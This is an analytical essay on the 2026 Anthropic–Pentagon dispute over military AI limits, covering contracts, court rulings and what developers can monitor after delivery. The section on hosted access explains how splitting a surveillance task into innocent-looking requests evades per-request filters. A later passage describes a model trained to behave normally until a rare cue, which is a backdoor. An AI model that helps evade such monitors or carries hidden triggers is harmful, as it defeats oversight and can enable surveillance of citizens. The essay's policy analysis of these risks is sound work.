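The first group relies on existing law. Michael cited "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and, for autonomous weapons, "lots of regulations" inside the department. Only Congress can change a surveillance statute, but the rules on autonomous weapons are largely Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite itself. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining what is appropriate, and an opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) calls the result a "policy vacuum". Hegseth's memorandum orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his directives.

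Even a statute needs someone to interpret it. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes that the government is "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". A contractor can dispute the government's interpretation, but the dispute may end months or years after the use in question. Her example is OpenAI's contract, which the company amended in March to say that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". OpenAI's published wording doesn't define domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to decide whether a broad search that collects information about Americans as a by-product is intentional. The Constitution and the surveillance statutes still apply whatever the contract says, as Tillipman acknowledges, but a court can't stop a secret use until someone finds out about it.

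The other half of the first group's case rests on the chain of command, which AI may weaken. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the people who work for the executive branch are one of the main checks on it. Soldiers and civil servants have their own duty to obey the law and can be prosecuted or disgraced for breaking it, so some will resist an unlawful order. Those penalties don't deter an AI system, and one system could eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. This is probably the best answer to the claim that existing checks suffice, because it explains how they could fail without any change in the law.

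There may also be fewer officials to do the checking. *Governance as a "Blocker"* (2026), a legal commentary on Hegseth's memorandum, warns that the Pentagon is giving officials more power to waive rules while retirements, buyouts and layoffs shrink its acquisition staff.

### Why a contract is a poor substitute for a statute

The second group accepts most of these criticisms and concludes that Congress should act. It objects to company limits mainly because they are written into contracts, an arrangement Tillipman calls "regulation by contract". A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public often can't read it. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, it didn't say what kind of agreement it was, which makes it hard to know what remedies the company has.

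Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to what the government is doing usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Press reports suggest that many of the military AI deals are instead "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form outside the main federal purchasing rules. The standard disputes law doesn't cover these agreements, so the company has only the remedies it negotiated.

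Contracts are also easy to change. OpenAI negotiated its deal in a few days, and Altman later said it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". After a public backlash, he announced new surveillance terms by posting an internal memo on X. The change may have been an improvement, but no legislature debated it, and the next one could make the terms worse. David Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, argues in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* that Anthropic's bans are just as fragile. A new chief executive or board could quietly drop them, he argues, and the company's plan to sell shares to the public adds pressure to avoid costly principles. So far the evidence is against him on this point, since Anthropic gave up a large customer rather than drop the bans.

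Rozenshtein argues for statutes because they can bind the military directly, whereas a supplier's ban ends when the government changes supplier. Only legislation would survive a change of supplier or of president. A statute addressed to the military would also cover a model the state builds itself, where no supplier could object.

Gantt's most original claim is that company limits make legislation less likely. He argues that if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, they would have taken effect quietly, so voters would have learned nothing about how the administration wanted to use AI and nobody would have pressed Congress to act. Abiri similarly worries that the more thorough a document like Anthropic's constitution for Claude is, the more it seems to settle questions that the public should still be arguing about.

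The record only partly supports this claim. Anthropic's bans attracted little notice until the Pentagon attacked them, and the dispute brought the issue to Congress. But public attention hasn't yet produced firm limits. A bipartisan Senate bill from October would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

Some writers see more value in contracts and company safeguards. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments should govern military AI through purchasing, by turning legal and policy aims into technical requirements before anyone builds the system. That can work well, but only if the buyer wants limits. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) concludes that a company's guardrails can't replace a state's duty to review its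 weapons but can add a layer of precaution. If so, those who would leave limits to government have a good case against relying on company limits, but a weaker one against having them.

### Waiting for legislatures

An obvious objection to the second group is that Congress is slow and often deadlocked. Gantt answers that an illusion of protection is more dangerous than a visible gap. He cites the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed CIA and FBI surveillance of Americans, the public was outraged, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978. He also cites the 2008 amendments, which followed more revelations, but they help his case less because they also let the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Exposure led to legislation both times, but not always to tighter limits. The public also had to wait years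 for the 1978 law, and by then the surveillance had already happened.

O'Keefe proposes a way to make delay less harmful. Congress would first pass a law that names the government functions most open to abuse and forbids the use of advanced AI in them by default. The president could then ask for permission to deploy a particular system by submitting a description of the model, its safeguards, its test results and who may use it. Congress would negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill. Narrow AI systems and testing would need no separate approval. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and vendors who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

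If Congress deadlocks under this scheme, the ban stays in place, whereas today the executive is free to act. The scheme also deals with Michael's point about prediction, because Congress would judge a specific system rather than have to foresee every use. O'Keefe admits that gridlock could then keep useful systems out of government, and he wants Congress to have its own technical staff to reduce that risk. The harder problem is passing the first law, since a president could veto it. His suggested list covers only domestic uses: criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. It would address Anthropic's concern about surveillance but leave autonomous weapons abroad to some other law.

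### If one supplier refuses, another may accept

Both groups also argue that refusal achieves little, because when a careful developer leaves, a careless one can take its place. Rozenshtein writes that if Anthropic "holds firm", the government will get unconstrained AI from someone else. By mid-February, the three other companies that had received the same demand from the Pentagon had agreed to remove their safeguards on unclassified military systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. Tillipman reports that Altman told his staff in March that he expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government "We'll do whatever you want".

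How much that matters depends on how good the replacement is. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. If it hasn't, refusal has at least gained time. The argument also has a problem as general advice. If a developer always gives way because a rival would, it lets the least careful company set the terms for the whole industry.

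The first group also has trouble claiming both that a supplier has a "veto", which requires switching suppliers to be hard, and that refusal is futile, which requires it to be easy. Michael seems to have thought it was hard, since Ma (2026) reports that he was shocked to discover how far the department relied on Anthropic. The second group can accept either answer, because company limits don't last if switching is easy, and an unelected supplier has too much power if it is hard.

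### Facts that would change the argument

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a bad decision by an elected government is better than a good one by a company. But several of the arguments above would gain or lose most of their force depending on the answers to these questions:

- What can a developer see or stop once the military has its model? Michael's fear of losing a model in mid-operation assumes that the developer keeps some control. So does any hope that a ban will restrain a customer who wants to break it.
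- What can a government do to a supplier that refuses, apart from buying elsewhere? A right to decline means little if using it can ruin the company.
- How long does it take to replace a model, and how much worse is the substitute? The "veto" argument needs a slow and painful change. The futility argument needs a quick one.
- Can a military get what it needs from an open-weight model, or by copying a supplier's model through distillation?
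- Could a government train a good enough model itself, and at what cost? If it could, supplier limits would stop mattering to it, and the second group's case for statutes would become much more urgent.
- Do lawyers, inspectors, courts and soldiers actually stop unlawful uses, including secret ones, when no outside company is involved? The first group's position depends on this more than on anything else.
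- Will legislatures pass binding limits, and can export controls or treaties restrain states that don't want them?

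## What a developer can see and stop after delivery

A developer can try to hold a military customer to its limits through contract terms, refusals trained into the model, automatic filters on requests, hosting, its own staff on site, and the power to withhold the next version. Filters and hosting give it real control only while it or its cloud partner runs the model. Once a copy is on a network the developer can't reach, the developer depends mostly on the customer's promises and on whatever behavior it trained into the model beforehand.

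| Means of control | What it detects or blocks | Who can switch it off | Form of delivery it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing directly; they give the developer a claim once it learns of a breach | Both parties, by amending the contract | Any |
| Trained refusals | Requests that look forbidden from the conversation alone | The developer, by training a more compliant version, or anyone who holds the weights and can retrain them | Any |
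| Automatic filters | Suspicious requests, and patterns across requests if the filter keeps records | Whoever runs the computers | Hosted access, if the developer is to see alerts |
| Hosting | The amount and type of use, and the content if the contract and design allow | The customer, by moving elsewhere or by getting a contract that bars suspension | Hosted access |
| Staff on site | Whatever the customer's people show them | The customer, which controls clearances and access | Any, with the customer's consent |
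| Withholding the next version | Nothing; it puts pressure on the customer afterwards | The customer, by changing supplier or keeping the old version | Any; often the only means left with a delivered copy |

### Contract terms

A developer can act on a breach of its usage policy only if someone notices it, and the developer is badly placed to do so when the customer has its own copy of the model. In its order of August 27, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the department's prompts. Amodei's public remarks fit that finding. When Bloomberg News asked him whether an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren had involved Anthropic's tools, he answered that he did not know, according to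 The Intercept.

A developer can always ask about an operation, as an Anthropic executive reportedly did after the Maduro raid. Michael then listed an executive's questions among his reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Suppliers ordinarily ask questions to check that a customer is keeping to a contract, so others who saw his reaction have a reason to ask less.

If a developer does learn of a breach, its claim may be against an intermediary rather than the military. Anthropic, for example, would probably have to start with the platform companies that agreed to its policy.

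### What OpenAI's contract adds to existing law

OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract on February 28, 2026, and added new language on March 2. The company's three stated red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The contract itself permits use for "all lawful purposes", and most of its limits repeat rules the Pentagon already has to obey.

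The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where a statute, a regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already need a human's approval. Intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the main surveillance statutes and an executive order. Domestic law enforcement must stay within the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police.

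The March language goes further by prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Agencies can buy such data without a warrant today, so the contract seems to forbid something the law allows. This isn't certain, because the new language opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use the service without a new agreement. That is a real restriction, but it isn't in the contract wording OpenAI quotes.

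OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", which would prevent the Pentagon from widening its permission by loosening its own policies. The published text supports this only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. Elsewhere it refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date, and a government lawyer could easily read those words to mean the law and policy in force on the day of use. Unpublished parts of the contract may be clearer.

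The other additions are technical. OpenAI will run the model only in the cloud and won't install it on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. That argument is good when a weapon has to keep working while an enemy jams its radio link, but weaker when the weapon stays connected, because a model in a data center could choose targets and send them over the link. Running only in the cloud narrows the range of autonomous weapons that could use the model, but I would not treat it as a complete barrier without the contract and filters as well.

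### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can train a model to decline certain kinds of request. Because this behavior is stored in the weights, it is the only safeguard that keeps working in a delivered copy without anyone's cooperation.

The weakness of relying on the model to refuse is that it can judge a request only from the information it has. It can't check whether the people in a spreadsheet are Americans, or whether an officer will review a list of targets before anyone fires. A user who leaves out the purpose of a task may get help with something forbidden, while another who describes legitimate work frankly may be refused. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes, and a model that refuses such requests is of little use to an air force that plans strikes.

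Developers therefore train military versions to refuse less. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Even so, refusals have counted against the company in court. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users requested. In the district court, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because the agency was using the commercial model, that incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a trained refusal can obstruct a government customer without anyone at the company intending it.

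A customer that holds the weights can try to train the refusals away, but it may not have the legal right to. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors before it can modify and upgrade military AI systems, with or without their help. A secure copy of a model doesn't automatically come with those rights. Most customers will also find it easier to ask the developer for a more compliant model, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI.

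### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The disputed phrase about OpenAI's "Mission Models" appears in version P00003 of the contract, in a list of what the company had to deliver. OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the company agreed to it.

The Intercept's evidence that it did is fairly good. In its lawsuit, The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on February 6, indicates that the company accepted the contents of the expanded P00003 that day.

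OpenAI says the text was a Pentagon draft and that the department agreed to remove the phrase. The government's lawyer first confirmed the text as the signed contract, then retracted that within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, said the confusion might have come from "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.

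Both accounts could be true if the two sides signed a later text under the same version number. The February 6 signature is the hardest fact for OpenAI to explain, and publishing the signed page would settle the matter.

How much the clause would have changed is also uncertain, because "minimal" has no numerical definition. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that it probably means "little or no safeguards". OpenAI says that it isn't giving the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or models without safety training. A model could fit both descriptions if it had gone through safety training but still refused almost nothing a soldier asked. Anthropic makes a milder promise of the same kind, that Claude Gov refuses less when working with classified material.

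### Filters on requests

A filter, or classifier, is a separate program that reads requests or answers and estimates how likely each is to break a rule. If the estimate is high enough, the system can block the answer or alert a person. A developer can adjust a filter without retraining the main model, and a filter that keeps records can detect patterns across requests that look harmless individually. However, the filter doesn't help the developer if the alerts go to somebody else.

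Claude Gov has a limited tool of this kind. The district court found that the tool records risk scores for prompts but can't intervene or affect the model's behaviour, and that Anthropic can't access the scores. Anthropic told the appeals court that after deployment it can't access or operate any classifiers, "probes" (tools that read a model's internal activity) or other monitoring systems. The Pentagon's own inspectors could use the scores to find misuse.

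OpenAI claims much more, saying that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and that running and updating its own classifiers will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Software on a classified network can score prompts without any human reading them, but a person with the right clearance has to examine what it flags, and somebody has to decide what happens next. OpenAI hasn't explained who those people are, how quickly they see an alert, or whether the Pentagon can overrule them. The blacked-out "System Oversight" section of its contract may well cover this. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on xAI and Google, but it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements, which could include one.

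### Hosting and the off switch

A developer can cut off a customer by cancelling its access if the model runs on the developer's computers, but not if the developer has handed over a copy. The district court found that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning it doesn't degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it.

Most of the technical detail came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. But the government offered nothing to rebut him and relied on part of his account. Its own claims also changed. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access "is not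 DoW's true concern". The evidence on this narrow point is about as strong as it could be without an outside technical inspection.

So a soldier worried about losing a model mid-battle has more to fear from hosted access than from Claude Gov. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. It doesn't say whether it could suspend the service immediately, and because the model runs on classified networks, that may depend on the cloud company. Still, the Pentagon expelled Anthropic, which had no off switch, and signed with OpenAI, which claims to control the safety software while the model is running. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about trusting the supplier, and about the supplier accepting lawful use, than about the technical arrangement.

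A cloud host can cut off some of a military customer's services, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge collection of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft opened a review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain Israeli defense ministry subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. He said that Microsoft doesn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

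By the time Microsoft suspended the services, Unit 8200 had reportedly moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of a Microsoft data center in the Netherlands. The Guardian reported that the move took place within days of the first article, and its sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft could withdraw its own services, but it couldn't stop the surveillance programme from continuing elsewhere.

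Microsoft also hadn't detected the problem itself, even though the recordings were on its machines. Smith said the review used business records, such as accounts and internal messages, because the company's privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's content. In May, after an earlier review, Microsoft had reported no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers. So hosting allowed Microsoft to stop a customer, but it learned of the problem from journalists. A developer that filters requests automatically might do better.

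A government can also negotiate a contract that prevents its suppliers from lawfully suspending service. Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to Israel since 2021 under a contract called Project Nimbus, worth about $1.2 billion. In October 2025 the same three news organisations, citing leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, reported that the contract forbids both companies to suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaks their normal terms, and imposes financial penalties if they do. The companies could still physically cut off access, but they would breach the contract. If Unit 8200 moved its data to Amazon as planned, and if the Nimbus terms cover that data, Amazon has agreed not to suspend service to the unit, which the unit's previous host could lawfully do.

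### The developer's staff on site

OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will work alongside the military and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". People can notice things that software misses, such as a team that keeps asking for help with an unusually specific dataset, and can informally ask a colleague what the dataset is for.

But the engineers' main job is to help. Under the contract amendment that The Intercept obtained, they help government staff install and use the system at places that include combatant commands. An engineer in that position sees what the users choose to show, and the government can withdraw the engineer's clearance or leave them out of a meeting. Secrecy rules also limit what the engineer may tell managers who lack the right clearance. OpenAI's phrase "in the loop" does not make clear whether the engineers can stop a request or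 only hear about it.

Security clearances alone don't let a company see much of how the military uses its model. Anthropic's staff had Top Secret clearances too, but the company told the courts that it had no direct visibility into how the Pentagon was using Claude.

### Withholding or changing the next version

Anthropic's strongest remaining influence comes before delivery, and in its brief the company accepted that it can influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". Its engineers can't patch Claude as they would ordinary software, because an update means training a new model to replace the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people would say.

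The appeals court used that concession against the company on September 25, when it voted two to one to uphold one of the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designations. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Judge Katsas had made the same point at the May hearing. Axios reported him saying that it didn't matter whether the court looked at the current model or at the one everyone knew the military would need "three months from now". Anthropic has since asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

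The majority is right on the facts that delivery doesn't end a developer's influence. Given Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, withholding an upgrade will affect the department fairly soon. But a developer that withholds the next version acts openly and slowly. The installed model keeps working, so nobody loses it during an operation, and the customer has time to find another supplier. This gives the developer far less control than the veto over military operations that Michael described.

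The government's lawyers were more worried that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a new version so that it failed or misbehaved when needed. The risk depends largely on whether the Pentagon's tests would catch the tampering. The district court observed that the government never explained in its record why testing would be insufficient. I think the government could have made a better case. Testers can try only a small fraction of the prompts a model will receive in use, and a developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it received a rare cue. Passing the tests is good evidence that a model is useful, but weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

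This risk applies to every supplier, which weakens the government's case. The government conceded in the district court that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that many defense software vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update without detection. Katsas's remark in May that "The model is unpredictable" could also describe ChatGPT or Gemini. Anthropic stood out because it had told the Pentagon which uses it wouldn't support, something a saboteur would have had every reason not to do.

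According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the legal test depends on what the company does rather than its motives. Under that test, an openly declared refusal and a hidden defect can both count as manipulation, because either one stops the model from doing what the customer asked. An engineer would treat them very differently, because the Pentagon can find a declared refusal in a day of testing and plan around it.

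### The same request under hosted access and in a delivered copy

Suppose a Pentagon analyst has lawfully bought the location records of millions of American phones. The analyst asks a model to name everyone who attended an anti-government protest in the past year and map each person's friends and relatives. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would cover this, and the language OpenAI added in March would too, on a natural reading.

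Under OpenAI's terms for hosted access, a request goes to a data center that runs the company's safety software. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier can score the request, block the answer and alert an employee with a security clearance, who can ask the Pentagon for an explanation. OpenAI can then adjust the filter to catch similar requests, and it can end the contract if the Pentagon persists. This assumes that the company has the access it describes.

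A careful analyst might still get past a filter by splitting the job across several requests. One request cleans up a table of coordinates, another groups devices that were in the same place at the same time, and a third matches overnight locations to addresses. Each looks like routine data work, so a filter that checks requests one at a time would probably pass them all. The developer has a better chance of detecting the job if the filter checks the whole sequence.

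When the analyst types the same request into a copy of Claude Gov delivered to the Pentagon's network, the model may also refuse, because its training came with it. If the analyst rewords the request and the model complies, the analyst has broken the usage policy. The monitoring tool can record a high risk score but can't block the answer, and Anthropic doesn't learn of the violation because the score stays inside the network.

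If a newspaper reports the programme eight months later, Anthropic can complain to the platform company that agreed to its policy and decline to supply the next version of Claude. But the copy already on the network will keep answering the analyst's questions until the Pentagon decides to remove it.

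## What a government can do to a supplier that refuses

Once a copy of Claude was running on the Pentagon's network, Anthropic couldn't stop anyone from using it. The government could put pressure on Anthropic by ending its purchases, excluding the company from defense supply chains, ordering it to supply the model anyway, or rewriting the standard terms on which agencies buy AI. In 2026 officials used, threatened or drafted each of these measures, and two federal courts disagreed about whether exclusion was legal.

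### From the first talks to the rehearing petition

Until autumn 2025 Anthropic and the government got on well. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government, agreed to make Claude available to all three branches. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon hadn't identified any supply-chain risk at Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

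The dispute began that autumn in the talks about GenAI.mil. Amodei and Michael started emailing on December 4, and their emails stayed courteous, but each side also made its case in public. Hegseth issued his any-lawful-use memorandum on January 9. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and weapons. By February, reporters were covering the talks.

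On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

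At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company and that no firm doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its email. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP".

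The formal findings came afterwards. On March 2 Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo describing the company as a threat. On March 3 Hegseth signed designations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received notice that it was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, in an order that the California court dates to March 5 and the appeals court to March 6, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

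Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because Congress requires challenges to a § 4713 exclusion to go straight to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Its other claims went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, who on March 26 temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. The judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But MeriTalk reported that they called this a "relatively contained risk" to one company and didn't want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

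Other parts of the government treated Anthropic less consistently. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to use it. But in June the Commerce Department used export controls against the company.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. A week later the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation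 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it, but only under § 4713. Lin's ruling prevents the agencies from enforcing the president's order, and prevents the Pentagon from enforcing the § 3252 designation or Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

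| Power | What it allows | Cost to the supplier | What it doesn't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary termination | Ending a contract and buying elsewhere | Income from that contract | Other agencies and private customers |
| § 3252 designation | Excluding a source from the Pentagon's national security systems | Defense income and reputation | Other agencies, and contractors' unrelated business |
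| § 4713 designation | Excluding a source from an agency's information technology, including as a subcontractor | Much the same, with a looser definition of risk | Private sales, and contractors' work for other customers |
| Defense Production Act | Making a company accept defense orders and fill them first | Freedom to turn the government away | Probably retraining, and perhaps contract terms |
| Lawful-use clause | Buying only from suppliers that accept every lawful use | A choice between its limits and federal sales | Suppliers that stay out of the federal market |

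### Ending the contract

A government's simplest response to a supplier's terms is to stop buying. Under standard federal contracts, an agency can terminate for its own convenience, without alleging a breach. It pays for work already done and for winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the unfinished work. The more flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses for AI set their own rules for termination. Lin's order does not limit the power to stop buying or require the Pentagon to use Claude.

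Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

The Constitution does put one limit on termination. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has protected government contractors, to a degree, from losing work because of what they say. At the hearing in California, the court asked the government's lawyer whether an agency could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Lin wrote that it was already settled that an agency could not do this. But a supplier would struggle to prove such a motive, since an agency can nearly always cite price, performance or terms as its reason.

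The government argued that termination wasn't enough because Claude could come back through a subcontractor. That worry is reasonable, since the model had reached the military through other companies' platforms. Lin replied that Michael hadn't mentioned this risk in his memo and that ordinary purchasing rules already deal with risky subcontractors. The government's own lawyers also weakened the argument. They told Lin that the Pentagon could instruct contractors not to use Claude even where the § 3252 designation didn't apply, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

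### Section 3252 and the hostile adversary

Congress passed the law that is now § 3252 in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains exposed the Pentagon to attack through the technology it bought. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. The secretary may do this only to guard against "the risk that an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system.

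Michael argued in his memo that Anthropic met this definition because its terms gave it an "operational veto". Lin disagreed. She read the statute as covering covert acts by a hostile party, and found support in a 2012 Pentagon instruction that describes the threat as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". On her reading, a vendor doesn't become an adversary because it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms" or asks awkward questions. If it did, the secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult, and the limits Congress wrote would have no effect.

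She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Before designating a supplier, the secretary must find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The six identical notices Hegseth sent to congressional committees discussed none. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, explaining that a reorganisation had made his office responsible for AI risks. A more careful secretary could avoid these mistakes. Lin's reading of "adversary" is a more lasting obstacle, because following the procedure would not turn an open disagreement over terms into sabotage.

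Even a valid § 3252 designation has no effect on other agencies and doesn't let the secretary forbid defense contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no basis in the statute. Just Security had earlier described the power as tailored to protecting the country's most sensitive military systems and warned against using it to settle an ideological dispute.

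### Section 4713 and the question of motive

Congress passed § 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The head of any executive agency can use it, and it covers a wider range of information technology. The only publicly reported use of either statute that Lawfare found before the Anthropic case was in September 2025.

Much of the definition in § 4713 matches the older one, but the differences matter. The risk it describes is that "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to disrupt or manipulate how it works. The person need not be an adversary, and "manipulate" sounds less sinister than "subvert". A week after Lin's ruling, the government told the appeals court that her decision didn't help Anthropic there because the two designations were separate actions under different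 laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's motives didn't matter under this wording. The majority relied on Claude's built-in restrictions, which had already blocked some government tasks, and on a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. That dispute had left the department unsure the model would work when needed.

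The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government. It argued that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage", according to *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. This is right as a description of risk, because a commander whose software stops working has the same problem whatever the supplier intended.

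It is less clear whether Congress gave agencies this power to deal with that kind of risk. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage, malicious functions and taking data. Lawyers often read such a catch-all as covering only acts similar to those listed, which would exclude a restriction the supplier has openly declared. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements describe different threats.

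Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the statute didn't authorise the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). That was enough to decide the case in Anthropic's favour, so she didn't address free speech. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, which is almost certainly a slip, since it would have given her no reason to dissent on that ground.)

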